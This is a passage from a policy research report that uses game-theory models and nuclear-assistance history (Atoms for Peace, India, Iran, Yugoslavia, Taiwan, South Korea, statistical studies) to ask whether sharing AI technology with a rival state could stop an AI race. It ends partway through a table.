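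Suppose the laggard would give up any race once the leader is five units ahead. The leader can then safely stop paying at that point. At a gap of 4, the laggard sees that one more discovery will end both the payments and its hopes of winning, so it races while it still can. The leader expects this and sees little point in paying at a gap of 3. The same reasoning applies at each smaller gap, so the two states never make the deal. A single large payment doesn't solve the problem, because the laggard can take the money and keep racing.

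Stafford and Trager find that cash fails and sharing works when ordinary discoveries come quickly but transformative AI is a long way off, because the laggard can then predict fairly well when the payments will end. If discoveries are rare, even a laggard that is one discovery from the end can expect payments for a long time, so the cash deal may survive. In some cases both kinds of deal work, and in others only cash does. Cash also lets the gap widen, which makes it less likely that an unforeseen event will bring the laggard back into the race.

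The paper also mentions hosted access to a model as a way to compensate the laggard without teaching it how the technology works. Like cash, hosted access would let the gap between leader and laggard widen. It is therefore safer than shared knowledge if the recipient defects, but the recipient can be less sure that the provider will continue it.

This objection to cash applies only if the provider keeps advancing. If the provider has also paused, its lead in knowledge does not grow, so the recipient's threat is not weakened by a widening gap. Cash and hosted access are therefore more credible in an agreement that binds every leading state than in one that binds only the recipient.

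### Deals that survive without monitoring

The basic model assumes that each state sees all of the other's actions. Stafford and Trager also tested two versions in which one side can see none of what it would need to check.

In the first, the laggard can do research in secret. It may then reach transformative AI before the leader does, and if the research goes badly, it still receives the leader's knowledge and falls no further behind. But it can't profit from its secret discoveries until it starts researching openly, and an accident would expose it. Under some assumptions the laggard would gain by cheating, so the leader never offers the deal. But the laggard can also do better by not cheating, particularly if transformative AI is many periods away or accidents are likely or damaging. By the same logic, a recipient that expected transformative AI within a few years would have more reason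 to cheat. Even a laggard that was sure of escaping detection might prefer to save the cost of research, since it will receive the leader's results anyway.

In the second version, the laggard can't see what the leader discovers, so the leader shares one unit on a fixed schedule, and the size of the gap now depends on luck. If the leader has a 40% chance of discovery per period and shares every third period, it has a 22% chance of discovering nothing between transfers, which narrows the gap by one unit, and a 35% chance of discovering two or three units, which widens the gap. If the gap closes completely, the leader has nothing left to share, and the laggard can't tell whether the leader is unlucky or cheating.

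Stafford and Trager find that such a deal can still hold if the chance and the value of a discovery are both moderate and any one discovery is unlikely to be transformative AI. The result is less reassuring if the deal works at only one gap between the two states, because a few unlucky periods could then push them outside the safe range without the laggard knowing.

### Shared knowledge and faster research

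It is unclear whether the model supports offering a recipient chips or training. Stafford and Trager count training foreign scientists as a form of sharing, but in their equations every transfer only adds units to the laggard's stock and leaves its chance of making a discovery unchanged. In reality, trained researchers and additional compute would raise that chance.

The worked case can be solved again with a faster laggard. Everything else stays the same, including the leader's 40% chance of discovery.

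| Laggard's chance of discovery per period | Gaps at which the deal holds |
|---|---|
| 40% | 2 |
| 42% | 3 to 6 |
| 50% | 10 or more |

Raising the laggard's chance from 40% to 42% ends a deal that worked at a gap of 2. A faster laggard also worries the leader more, so the leader becomes willing to share at wider gaps, and a new deal becomes possible at gaps of 3 to 6. At 50%, the leader would share at any gap, but the laggard accepts only if it is at least ten units behind. Training and compute therefore don't rule out such a deal, but the provider needs a much larger lead to make one.

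These figures assume that the laggard keeps its extra speed after it leaves the deal. If that extra speed came from rented chips that the provider could switch off at once, the deal at a gap of 2 would survive, unless the laggard could race in secret.

Gan makes a similar distinction in a model of a pause. The follower advances both by absorbing the leader's ideas and through its own research, which grows with its compute. Gan kept the follower six months behind and at the same initial speed, and varied only the source of its progress. An agreement is supportable when each country's gain from cooperating is at least as large as the burden of the monitoring needed to deter a secret breakout.

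| Share of the follower's initial progress that comes from the leader | Time to catch a leader that has stopped | Agreement is supportable until |
|---|---|---|
| 81% | 12.0 months | Month 18.9 |
| 61% | 9.1 months | Month 8.0 |
| 41% | 7.6 months | Month 2.5 |
| None | 6.0 months | Never |

As the follower approaches a leader that has stopped, it runs out of ideas to borrow, but its own research keeps speeding up. A recipient that depends on the provider's ideas is therefore less dangerous than one that moves just as fast on its own. The dates depend on assumed payoffs, so the pattern matters more than the exact months. This pattern suggests that Stafford and Trager's result applies best to finished knowledge, such as older methods and tested designs, and much less to the means of producing new knowledge.

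Even sharing finished knowledge requires deciding what counts as a unit. Stafford and Trager suggest that a leader might share all its research up to a certain date, or disclose particular milestones on a schedule. A rule based on dates would be simple, but if AI progress sped up, a two-year delay would leave the recipient further behind each year, and the provider might eventually lose its reason to share.

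### When narrowing the gap brings a laggard back

The bargain above assumes that sharing reduces accidents because the laggard stops experimenting. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, another preliminary draft, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) study what happens without such a bargain, when each state decides for itself how much risk to take.

Each state has one of three levels of knowledge, and at the highest level the technology is safe. Below that level, a state can either wait or deploy the technology before fully understanding it. A more capable version is more likely to win the race, but also more likely to cause a disaster. A disaster reduces each state's payoff by 1, and losing the race reduces the loser's payoff by an amount between 0 and 1. This amount is called enmity because it measures how bad a rival's victory would be.

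The effect of catching up depends on enmity multiplied by how well the laggard's less advanced technology performs:

- If the product is very low, neither state deploys early, whether or not the laggard catches up.
- In a middle range, the laggard waits while it is behind but deploys if it draws level. Helping it catch up raises the risk of disaster.
- If the product is high, the laggard cuts corners because it is behind. Once it has caught up, it can get the same performance more safely, so the risk falls.

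A provider that builds up a friendly or weak recipient may create a new competitor. Building up a hostile and fairly capable recipient might make it more careful, although few governments would want to test this on a serious rival. Stafford and colleagues caution against reading the result as advice to close capability gaps, and suggest that reducing enmity may work better.

In the model, offering safety research instead can also backfire. In one example with an enmity of 0.3, both states are cautious when deploying their most capable version carries more than about a 20% risk of disaster. If safety research brings this risk below about 17%, both deploy at every stage of the race, and the overall risk can rise.

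### Is parity dangerous?

Models from 2026 give different results for rivals that are nearly level. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each choose between racing to superintelligence and pausing. Near parity, both race unless they think losing control of AI would be extremely harmful. With a wider gap, the leader may pause out of caution while the state behind races to overtake it. A leading provider that paused might see the recipient race to overtake it even if it had given the recipient nothing.

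In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) find that restraint can be stable when two firms are tied. In their model, each firm can speed up or slow down at any time, while safety research advances at a fixed pace. Once the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible. In one equilibrium, the leading firm slows down and lets its rival catch up, and then both advance only as fast as safety research does. The leader makes no transfers, but gives up its lead because the restraint that follows is worth more to it.

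This works only if the risk of disaster is high enough. Suppose a firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate of 2, its rival's progress lowers them at a rate of 1, and safety research moves at half the firms' top speed. The two firms can sustain joint restraint only if the effective rate of disaster from racing is at least 0.5. Between 0.5 and 1, restraint and racing are both possible, so a firm that slows down can't be sure its rival will do the same. Hidden progress makes restraint harder to sustain, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

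The two models' results probably differ mainly because only one model has a permanent winner. In Stafford and Trager's model, the first state to reach transformative AI wins a permanent prize, so a laggard that is one step behind can gain a lot by racing to get there first. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a lead brings higher profits but never settles the contest. A provider should therefore worry more about narrowing the gap if it expects AI to bring a decisive advantage than if it expects a long competition with no clear winner.

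Sharing may also speed up AI development as a whole. In *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026), developers that cooperate and share intellectual property progress faster, which increases the expected damage unless a fee offsets it. Stafford and Trager's deal avoids this problem because the laggard does no research of its own, but a joint research program would not avoid it.

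### Two promises that pull in opposite directions

A recipient has to stay capable enough for its restraint to be worth sharing technology for, or it can't trust the provider to keep sharing. But if it becomes too capable, the provider can't trust it not to race. In the worked example, the deal holds when the recipient has a 24% chance of winning a race and fails at 17% and at 35%. No government could estimate a real rival's chances that precisely.

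Both sides must also be willing to carry out the threat to race. In Gan's model, a leader facing an 80% chance of catastrophe in a race would rather keep waiting than respond to a breakout, so its threat does not deter one. The threat becomes credible only after about six months of safety research during the pause. A recipient that feared catastrophe as much might likewise keep waiting even if the provider stopped sharing technology.

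A provider that misjudges the gap can correct one that is slightly too wide more easily than one that is too narrow. If the gap in the worked case turns out to be 3, the leader can hand over one older unit to bring it down to 2, and it is better off by 0.8 than if it had raced. At a gap of 1, the leader can't take knowledge back, and the laggard does better by racing immediately than by waiting for the leader to pull ahead again. This is a reason to begin with small transfers and add to them later. But a provider can also wait too long, because at a gap of 4 the leader would rather race than hand over the two units needed to restore the deal.

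## Case histories of civilian nuclear assistance

Civilian nuclear assistance included materials such as fuel, which a supplier could stop sending, as well as reactors and training, which stayed with the recipient. The models omit this difference because they treat a benefit as a single quantity that passes from provider to recipient.

### What Atoms for Peace supplied

US law kept almost the whole nuclear field secret from 1946 to 1954. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Enduring Effects of Atoms for Peace*, Eisenhower abandoned this policy largely because the Soviet Union would soon be able to offer nuclear help too, and American officials feared a propaganda defeat in the developing world. According to Krige's *Atoms for Peace, Scientific Internationalism and Scientific Intelligence*, the United States also wanted to draw attention away from its rapid build-up of nuclear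 weapons and to use research reactors as bargaining chips with countries that had uranium to sell. Belgium, Argentina and Brazil, all major uranium suppliers, were among the first to benefit.

A 1954 U.S. law allowed nuclear exports to countries that promised not to use them for weapons. Under agreements that began in June 1955, a partner typically received design information for a research reactor and uranium enriched to 20%, up to 6 kilograms at a time. Bomb designers prefer uranium enriched to roughly 90%. The United States had signed 39 of these agreements by 1961. By early 1956 it had also reviewed 25,000 technical reports and fully declassified about a third of them.

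In 1979, the US Congress's audit office, GAO, tried to add up US civilian nuclear assistance. *Difficulties in Determining if Nuclear Training of Foreigners Contributes to Weapons Proliferation* lists about $9 million in research reactor grants to 35 countries, as well as 87 libraries of about 60,000 documents each. Some 13,500 foreigners from outside the Soviet bloc took part in research at US government laboratories between 1955 and early 1977.

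The Soviet Union made similar offers to its allies. The CIA's *The Soviet Union and the Atom*, which covers 1954 to 1958, found that most of the research reactors and cyclotrons (particle accelerators) that Moscow had promised in 1955 were operating. Some recipients were already trying to depend less on Moscow, mostly by building up their own facilities for training scientists.

American officials generally understood that civilian aid could help a weapons program. In September 1955 the physicist Isidor Rabi, who chaired the scientific advisers to the US Atomic Energy Commission, warned that without effective international controls "even a country like India" would start making weapons once it could produce some plutonium. Officials counted on safeguards to prevent this, but they did not enforce their own rules strictly, and other suppliers' rules were looser.

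### India

Under an April 1956 agreement described in NonPro Archive's *CIRUS Reactor* (1956), Canada paid to design and manufacture India's reactor, later called CIRUS, and to supervise its installation. India provided the site, labor and local materials, and promised to use the reactor only for peaceful purposes.

CIRUS was well suited to making plutonium. In any uranium reactor, some of the uranium turns into plutonium, which can be separated from the spent fuel by reprocessing and used in a bomb. CIRUS ran on natural uranium, so India did not have to enrich its fuel, but the reactor needed heavy water, supplied by the United States, to sustain the chain reaction. The Arms Control Association dates a sale of 10 tons to February 1955, while a US embassy cable (Schneider 1974, *Indian Nuclear Explosion*) puts the agreement in 1956. Reactors use up fuel but lose little heavy water, so India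 retained the benefit of the supply.

Canada also trained Indian staff and sent experts to help build and start the reactor. American government laboratories taught many more Indians in general courses on nuclear engineering.

The controls on CIRUS were weak. India kept the records and audited the fuel itself once a year, although Canada could ask for a joint audit. In 1968 Canadian experts told American diplomats that India had irradiated fuel lightly enough to produce weapons-grade plutonium, according to Firstpost's *US was wary of India's nuclear programme even in 1960s*, a report on declassified papers. The experts thought India could make up to 12 kilograms a year.

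That estimate fits a common rule of thumb that a natural-uranium reactor makes about one gram of plutonium a day for each megawatt of heat output. CIRUS was a 40-megawatt reactor, so 300 days at full power would produce 40 × 300 = 12,000 grams, or 12 kilograms, compared with about 6 kilograms in the Nagasaki bomb.

India maintained that "peaceful purposes" included peaceful nuclear explosions. The United States told India in 1970 that it did not accept this reading, as Schneider recalled in a cable dated May 18, 1974. That day, India had exploded a device made with plutonium from the CIRUS reactor. The National Security Archive's *The Nixon Administration and the Indian Nuclear Program, 1972-1974* (2011) describes the reactor's safeguards as lax. Neither supplier could undo the transfer, and CIRUS operated until 2010.

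India separated the plutonium in its own plant at Trombay, near Mumbai. Much of the knowledge it needed was already public. GAO notes that the United States had declassified nearly all the basic chemistry and practical technology of reprocessing for civilian use.

The United States gave India more than $93 million in nuclear loans and grants between 1954 and 1974. Three-quarters of this went to a power reactor at Tarapur, which contributed little to India's 1974 nuclear test. The plutonium for the test came from a research reactor that needed only a modest amount of American heavy water, so the price of the aid was a poor guide to its risk.

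Competition for India's friendship also weakened the conditions on aid. When Washington offered a standard research reactor in May 1955, Homi Bhabha, the head of India's nuclear program, declined it and asked instead for a power reactor without essential safeguards, which he called "onerous." The United States insisted on safeguards for a power reactor. But it was so eager to keep India from moving toward the communist countries that it offered the heavy water for CIRUS four years before the reactor was finished.

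Without this aid, India would probably have lacked a source of plutonium for some years. Foreign Policy's *Dateline New Delhi* (1986) calls heavy water essential to the 1974 bomb and says India's newest reactors still depended on it twelve years later. But India would still have had capable scientists and at least one other partner, France. The two countries signed a nuclear cooperation agreement in 1951, two years before Eisenhower's speech, according to a Wilson Center publication. In 1985 India started up a larger research reactor that it had built itself. The aid therefore seems to have sped up the bomb rather than made it possible, though it's hard to say by how much, because Indian engineers had learned a good deal from running CIRUS.

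### Iran

The United States gave Iran civilian nuclear assistance from 1957 until the 1979 revolution. Fuhrmann, in *Iran's Nuclear Program*, lists a research reactor in Tehran, enriched uranium to fuel it, and hot cells, which are shielded chambers where workers can handle highly radioactive material and separate plutonium. In return, Washington hoped for a stronger alliance and some influence over Iran's oil prices.

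The main US government courses trained few Iranians in the 1950s and 1960s. In mid-1978, Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee began a two-year program for staff of Iran's nuclear technology center at Esfahan, with a planned first group of 20 to 29 trainees. The US government had waived about $162,000 in charges because it hoped American firms would sell Iran six to eight power reactors. The program ended in early 1979, when Iran stopped paying for it.

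The revolutionary government inherited the reactor and the hot cells. Between 1988 and 1992 it secretly experimented, on a small scale, with reprocessing fuel pellets it had irradiated in the Tehran reactor. The reactor's power is 5 megawatts, an eighth of CIRUS's. By the rule of thumb above, even a natural-uranium reactor of that size would need about four years to make 6 kilograms of plutonium, and Tehran's enriched fuel yields much less.

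Without American aid, Iran would probably have lacked a place to irradiate the pellets, and its chemists would have had less practice handling them. Iran would still have had its more important route to a bomb, uranium enrichment, which relied on centrifuge technology from the network of the Pakistani metallurgist Abdul Qadeer Khan.

The reactor also affected that second route. The United States stopped sending fuel after the revolution, and Iran later bought some from Argentina. When this supply ran low, Iran began enriching uranium to nearly 20% in 2010, saying it needed fuel for the reactor. Cutting off a recurring benefit can therefore give the recipient a motive and a civilian justification for producing it itself.

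### Where the trainees went

The United States ran three main courses for foreign nuclear engineers between 1955 and 1965, two at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago and one at Oak Ridge. Foreigners filled 784 places, and the table gives GAO's figures for seven countries. The totals count places, so anyone who attended more than one course is counted more than once.

| Country | Argonne, 1955–60 | Argonne, 1960–65 | Oak Ridge, 1959–65 | Total |
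|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 30 | 75 | 16 | 121 |
| India | 15 | 50 | 8 | 73 |
| Pakistan | 21 | 3 | 12 | 36 |
| Taiwan | 14 | 7 | 6 | 27 |
| South Korea | 22 | 4 | 0 | 26 |
| South Africa | 1 | 10 | 5 | 16 |
| Iran | 3 | 3 | 5 | 11 |

The teaching was unclassified, but it touched on reprocessing, plutonium handling and the metallurgy of reactor materials. The former Argonne students on GAO's list include the chairman of Pakistan's Atomic Energy Commission, the director of Taiwan's Institute of Nuclear Energy Research, and the general manager of South Africa's uranium enrichment corporation. All three organizations did work that served a nuclear weapons program.

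The number of trainees a country sent is very little help in predicting whether it pursued weapons. Japan took more training places than any other country and has never built a bomb, while South Africa took 16 and built several. Training may well have mattered in each country that did pursue weapons.

GAO concluded that no one could accurately estimate how much the training had contributed to the spread of nuclear weapons. Nobody could know the intentions of the trainees or of their governments, and by 1979 US agencies no longer routinely tracked what former trainees were doing.

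### The IAEA as a channel for skills

The IAEA both promotes and inspects civilian nuclear technology. Its technical cooperation program pays for equipment, expert visits, courses and fellowships abroad. Much of this work has little to do with weapons, including projects that have helped to eradicate tsetse flies, control disease and breed better crops.

A government and IAEA staff develop a technical cooperation project over about a year, and the agency's 35-member Board of Governors then approves it for its whole life, usually three to four years. According to GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2009), the program had 1,290 projects under way in June 2008 and awarded about 1,600 fellowships a year. Countries can qualify without joining the NPT or accepting inspections of all their nuclear activities, and India, Israel and Pakistan have received help.

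The United States, which paid about a quarter of the program's budget, tried to screen proposals for proliferation risk. Its Department of Energy and national laboratories reviewed 1,565 proposals between 1998 and 2006. For 1,519 of them (97%), the reviewers had only the project's title, so they could not tell what equipment or teaching the agency meant to provide.

The IAEA has sometimes refused requests. In 2006 it turned down Iran's application for help with a heavy-water reactor near Arak. Iran said the reactor would make medical isotopes, but the United States and other members pointed out that it could also make plutonium. A plan for a particular reactor is fairly easy to assess, but a fellowship is harder because the same course can serve several careers. Between 1958 and 1976, 11 countries hosted 65 IAEA fellowships in reprocessing. In 1977 the agency began requiring a fellow's home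 country to accept safeguards on any facility that would benefit from training in sensitive technologies.

The IAEA also supported uranium prospecting in Pakistan and North Korea. Ore is a long way from a weapon, but a state outside the NPT that finds its own can process it in plants that aren't inspected. Uranium bought from abroad usually comes with safeguards attached.

The IAEA helped Pakistan find uranium ore in its own territory. Domestic uranium became more valuable after 1976, when Canada stopped supplying fuel for Pakistan's first power reactor. Without the IAEA's help, Pakistan would probably have developed its deposits more slowly, but the critical equipment for the bomb came from elsewhere. A. Q. Khan had worked for a Dutch company in the 1970s and brought home knowledge of its centrifuges, and Pakistan used that knowledge to enrich uranium.

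North Korea's plutonium came from a reactor at Yongbyon that started up in 1986 and ran on natural uranium, so the country needed its own ore. North Korea built the reactor itself, based on a published British design. Fuhrmann notes that the Soviet Union had trained North Korean scientists under a civilian program, and Soviet geologists had looked for uranium in the country as early as the 1940s. The IAEA's prospecting aid may have made mining more efficient, but the Soviet training was probably harder to replace.

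### Yugoslavia

The cases so far suggest that aid helps a weapons program, whether a little or a lot. Hymans (2011), in *Proliferation Implications of Civil Nuclear Cooperation*, argues that aid can also harm a program by giving scientists contacts and career prospects outside their government's control. Yugoslavia under President Tito is a demanding test of this argument because it had a fairly advanced economy, received unusually generous aid and eventually ordered work on a bomb.

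The Soviet Union built a 6.5-megawatt research reactor at the Vinča institute near Belgrade and gave Yugoslavia ownership of the fuel. The United States provided another reactor and $150,000 in equipment for a laboratory to extract plutonium. Norwegian engineers began teaching reprocessing in 1962, and in 1966 the staff at Vinča extracted their first small quantities of plutonium. Political scientists now call such help sensitive nuclear assistance, a term that covers weapon design, weapons-usable material, and plants for enriching uranium or separating plutonium.

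In 1974, a few weeks after India's nuclear test, Tito told Yugoslavia's military and scientific leaders to build a bomb. They had made essentially no progress by the time he died in 1980, and the project ended in 1987.

Hymans explains the failure using the economist Albert Hirschman's idea that people who are unhappy with an organization can stay loyal, protest ("voice") or leave ("exit"). Foreign contacts made loyalty less attractive to Yugoslav scientists, because they could not publish secret weapons research and their colleagues abroad disapproved of it. The contacts also made protest safer and leaving easier.

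Most of the 440 young scientists who trained abroad in the 1950s returned, but many of the most talented did not. According to Hymans, many of those who returned did so because they could not find a good position in the West. Of the seven men who led the three main nuclear institutes in the program's first decade, six had resigned by 1961, and four of those had left the country. The seventh followed in 1964. When a French delegation visited Vinča in 1968, a fifth of the scientists on its staff were working abroad.

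Others stayed and obstructed the program. Ivan Supek, who founded the institute in Zagreb, steered it toward theoretical physics to keep it out of weapons work. He also opposed buying the Soviet reactors. He used his international reputation to make it hard for the head of the secret police, who ran the nuclear commission, to get rid of him. In 1955 the government ordered the institute to design a reactor that could produce plutonium, but the work made little progress.

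The physicist Dragoslav Popović received training abroad that seemed dangerous, but he later worked on nuclear safeguards. While working in Norway in the early 1950s, he published measurements on uranium-235, the isotope used in bombs, that the nuclear powers had kept secret. He then went home to Vinča, in Yugoslavia. In 1961 he became the IAEA's director of safeguards, and he helped persuade Yugoslavia to accept inspections.

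It is less clear how much foreign aid contributed to the failure. Hymans regards bad management as the main cause and claims only that aid made the collapse faster and harder to reverse. The government's interest also wavered. In 1961 an order from the top stopped discussions of a reactor for bomb-grade plutonium, and in 1966 the program lost half its funding. Yugoslavia had opened its borders around then, so many scientists could have left without a fellowship. The evidence is more convincing for the 1950s, when the borders were still closed and a fellowship was one of the few ways out.

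Without the aid, Yugoslavia would have had fewer reactors and less experience with plutonium, but it might have kept more of the people who could use them. A Norwegian expert who visited in 1952, before most of the aid arrived, was impressed by the scientists and thought the program lacked only money.

Hymans expects the same effect mainly in smaller developing countries with badly run programs. India had enough scientists to absorb the losses and managed its program well. Emigrants can also come back, as Khan did from the Netherlands. Foreign training is therefore a risky way to weaken a weapons program, and it is likely to fail if the recipient can keep its trainees from leaving.

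### Why equipment may not turn into capacity

*Stop Helping Me*, an unpublished 2010 paper by the political scientist Alexander Montgomery, argues more broadly that assistance can impede a nuclear program. Hymans draws two points from Montgomery's work. First, suppliers often do not or cannot pass on tacit knowledge, the skill people gain through practice that documents do not fully convey. Second, recipients may lack the organization to learn from what they receive, and end up able to run a finished plant but not to build or adapt one.

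Two Chinese historians whom Hymans cites, Liu Yanqiong and Liu Jifeng, found that Soviet technicians in China in the 1950s shared little of what they knew, so their help mattered less to the Chinese bomb than many accounts suggest. Free equipment can also be a distraction if nobody has decided what it is for. A French visitor to Yugoslavia's Vinča institute in 1961 found a jumble of equipment and concluded that the institute took whatever was newest without a coherent plan.

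Matthew Kroenig, who has studied sensitive nuclear assistance, accepts that tacit knowledge is important but draws the opposite lesson, that a supplier is especially dangerous if it provides the hands-on skill a program lacks. Both views could be right about different transfers, since a crate of instruments may add almost nothing while a few years of working beside experienced engineers could add a great deal.

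### Taiwan and South Korea

In the 1970s Taiwan and South Korea both moved toward nuclear weapons while relying on the United States for their civilian programs. The Arms Control Association lists both among the cases in which the system that grew out of Atoms for Peace detected and stopped an attempt to divert civilian technology.

South Korea began to explore nuclear weapons in the early 1970s, after the United States withdrew a division of its troops. It arranged to buy a reprocessing plant from France, but its power program depended on American reactors, enriched fuel and loans. The United States threatened to withhold financing for South Korea's second power reactor, hinted that the alliance was at risk, and also pressed France. South Korea gave up the plant in January 1976.

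Taiwan had bought a 40-megawatt research reactor from Canada, of the same basic type as CIRUS, and was building a small reprocessing laboratory at its Institute of Nuclear Energy Research. Under American pressure, it promised in 1976 not to reprocess fuel, and it dismantled the laboratory the next year. Taiwan had a lot to lose, since nuclear power stations that needed enriched fuel would supply about half of the island's electricity by the mid-1980s.

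The pressure did not end either country's interest. South Korean scientists secretly separated a little plutonium in 1982 and enriched a little uranium in 2000. Taiwan resumed weapons research in the 1980s. Washington learned of it from Chang Hsien-yi, a CIA informant who was the institute's deputy director and had earned a doctorate at the University of Tennessee. After he fled to the United States in 1988, Taiwan shut down its research reactor at American insistence. Chang is a rare case in which foreign training gave a provider a source inside the program.

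*Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller 2022) disputes the view that energy programs are an easy route to a bomb. In the 1970s Victor Gilinsky, a US nuclear regulator, had called them the "quickest, cheapest, and least risky route." Taiwan and South Korea help explain why Gilinsky's claim was often wrong. Large power programs gave them engineers and equipment, but also gave the United States something valuable to withhold.

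A supplier's leverage depends on what it provides and who else could provide it. Taiwan and South Korea had to keep buying enriched fuel, so the benefit was recurring. India could run its CIRUS reactor on its own natural uranium. It needed enriched fuel for the Tarapur power plant, and after 1978 the United States tried to use this to make India accept inspections of all its nuclear facilities. India refused, and France took over the supply in 1982.

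The United States also had leverage beyond fuel. Taiwan and South Korea both relied on it for protection against a hostile neighbor, which no French company could provide. A provider of hosted AI models or cloud computing would have less leverage over a recipient that did not also need its protection.

### What the histories leave open

Case histories are most useful for tracing how one event led to another. Records connect the 1956 agreement to the plutonium in India's 1974 device, and letters and interviews show why particular Yugoslav scientists left. These two cases are enough to refute the claims that peaceful aid never contributes to a bomb and that it always strengthens the recipient.

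Case histories are much less useful for estimating how often either outcome occurs, because historians tend to write about countries where something dramatic happened, and research reactors in most recipient countries attract little attention. Hymans chose Yugoslavia partly to correct the usual focus on India. He thinks Yugoslavia's experience may be more typical, but says more case studies are needed to be sure.

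The effect of aid is also hard to separate from the reasons a government wanted it. India already had an ambitious nuclear program and a persistent advocate in Bhabha before the heavy water arrived. A government considering weapons may seek more help than one that isn't, so a link between aid and later weapons work would not prove that the aid caused it.

Comparing similar cases helps only a little in judging whether aid leads to weapons programs. India and Taiwan received closely related reactors from the same country, and only India exploded a bomb. But Taiwan depended on American protection, had a smaller scientific community and began operating its reactor in 1973, a year before India's test made suppliers more cautious. Any of these could explain the difference. A study that covers every recipient can at least measure how often weapons programs followed aid and try to adjust for such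 differences.

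## Statistical studies of nuclear assistance

Most statistical studies of this question use country-years, where each row of data covers one country in one year, such as Argentina in 1970. Each row records whether the country had received nuclear help, how rich and threatened it was, and whether it moved toward a weapon. Researchers then compare how often weapons activity followed in rows where the country had received help and in rows where it had not.

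The studies measure two outcomes, pursuit and acquisition. A state pursues a weapon when it takes serious steps toward one, such as a cabinet decision or work on technology that has no other use. It acquires one when it explodes a device or assembles a usable weapon.

### Ordinary and sensitive assistance

In *Spreading Temptation* (2009), Fuhrmann analyzed more than 2,000 bilateral agreements on civilian nuclear cooperation signed between 1950 and 2000. Countries that received peaceful assistance were more likely to start weapons programs and more likely to complete them, especially if they also faced security threats. The link held even for help that suppliers usually consider harmless, such as training scientists or providing research and power reactors. Fuhrmann concludes that "proliferation-proof" assistance does not exist. He argues that trained staff and working reactors make a weapons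 program cheaper, so a smaller threat is enough to make a government start one.

In *Importing the Bomb* (2009), Kroenig studied 156 countries from 1945 to 2000 and counted only sensitive nuclear assistance, such as help with weapon designs or reprocessing plants. Twelve countries received it for the first time between 1958 and 1997. Nine of the 156 countries acquired nuclear weapons between 1945 and 2000, and three of those (China, Israel and Pakistan) had received sensitive assistance.

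Kroenig used a hazard model, which estimates the risk that a state without nuclear weapons acquires them at a given time. The model adjusts for income, industrial capacity, rivalries, alliances with nuclear powers, type of government and openness to trade. Sensitive assistance raised the risk by 711%, to about eight times that of a similar state without it. In a second comparison, limited to 18 countries that had weapons programs, the risk was about four times as high with assistance as without it. The second result is more informative because all 18 countries had already decided to seek weapons.

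Sensitive assistance probably helps because it removes the hardest steps. A recipient gets designs that already work and needs less trial and error to run its plants. When China supplied Pakistan with enrichment technology in the early 1980s, for example, Chinese technicians stayed until the plant was fully operational. Iraq had much less help, and it tried several enrichment methods without success between 1981 and 1991.

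A country's own industry mattered even more than foreign help. States that made steel and had more than 5,000 megawatts of generating capacity had about 31 times the risk of states below that threshold.

*Talking Peace, Making Weapons*, by Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow (2014), examines multilateral assistance through IAEA technical cooperation since 1972. Countries that received projects related to the nuclear fuel cycle, which runs from uranium mining to the reprocessing of spent fuel, were more likely to seek nuclear weapons. In *Nuclear Posture, Nonproliferation Policy, and the Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, Gartzke and Kroenig (2014) suggest that the agency consider changing or scaling back these projects. That would not affect its work on crops and disease.

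### The dispute over reactors

All three studies suggest that help with the fuel cycle is dangerous, but they leave more doubt about ordinary help, such as reactors and general training. In *Correspondence*, Bluth, Kroenig and two colleagues (2010) responded to Fuhrmann's article in *International Security*, the journal that had published it.

Kroenig, one of the four, had already reported contrary evidence. He tested whether countries that had ever received foreign help to build a research or power reactor were more likely to acquire weapons. They were less likely to do so in every version of the model, and the association was statistically significant in some, meaning that chance alone would seldom produce it. Kroenig suggests that the NPT bargain may be working, with some countries accepting reactors and giving up the weapons option.

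The two results conflict less than they appear to. Fuhrmann's data cover many kinds of agreements and both outcomes, while Kroenig tested completed help with reactors and looked mainly at acquisition. Kroenig also added the reactor variable to models that already included sensitive assistance. If a reactor program makes it easier to obtain a reprocessing plant later, the whole effect is attributed to the later help in such a model, and the reactor looks safer than it was.

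The results also depend heavily on where researchers draw the line between ordinary and sensitive help. Kroenig does not count reactors as sensitive, so his list of recipients omits India, even though the CIRUS reactor contributed to its 1974 test. The list also omits Yugoslavia, even though it received help with extracting plutonium. Adding India would strengthen the link between assistance and the bomb, while adding Yugoslavia would weaken it.

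### Countries with power reactors

Miller asked the narrower question of whether countries with nuclear energy programs were more likely to seek or acquire weapons. Miller counted a country as having an energy program if it was operating or building a reactor to generate electricity, and did not count research reactors.

Twenty-eight countries had nuclear energy programs and never pursued weapons between 1945 and 2009. Seventeen countries pursued weapons after 1954, when the first power reactor began supplying electricity. Ten had an energy program during the pursuit, but only five had started the energy program first. Argentina was the only one with a working power reactor before its weapons program began, and scholars disagree about whether it ever intended to build a bomb.

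The table gives Miller's yearly rates for 1954 to 2000 and the number of weapons programs those rates imply. It splits the same 15 starts in two ways.

| Power reactors in the country | Country-years | Weapons programs started | Yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None operating | 5,606 | 14 | 0.25% |
| At least one operating | 592 | 1 | 0.17% |
| None operating or under construction | 5,418 | 11 | 0.20% |
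| At least one operating or under construction | 780 | 4 | 0.51% |

Countries with working reactors started weapons programs slightly less often than other countries. If reactors under construction also count, countries with energy programs started weapons programs two and a half times as often as countries without them. However, countries that build power reactors tend to be richer and more industrial, which could explain the difference.

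Miller therefore adjusted for income and industry. The odds of starting a weapons program in a given year were then 1.4 times as high with an energy program as without one, a difference well within what chance could produce. The same model gives an odds ratio of 7.2 for industrial capacity. Miller ran nine models, with three measures of energy programs and different sets of controls. The estimated effect of an energy program was negative in seven and not statistically significant in any.

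The results for acquisition are similar. Four of the nine countries that had an energy program at the end of their pursuit acquired weapons (44%), compared with three of the eight that had no such program (38%).

### Why an energy program may restrain a state

Miller accepts that a nuclear energy program makes a bomb technically easier to build, but argues that it also creates political obstacles by making a weapons program harder to hide and sanctions more painful.

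A country with an energy program buys equipment abroad, runs large and visible sites, and usually has to admit inspectors. Miller tested whether this helped American intelligence agencies, using 60 declassified assessments of 15 countries that were pursuing weapons.

| Country being assessed | Agencies underestimated the program | Agencies overestimated it | Agencies were about right |
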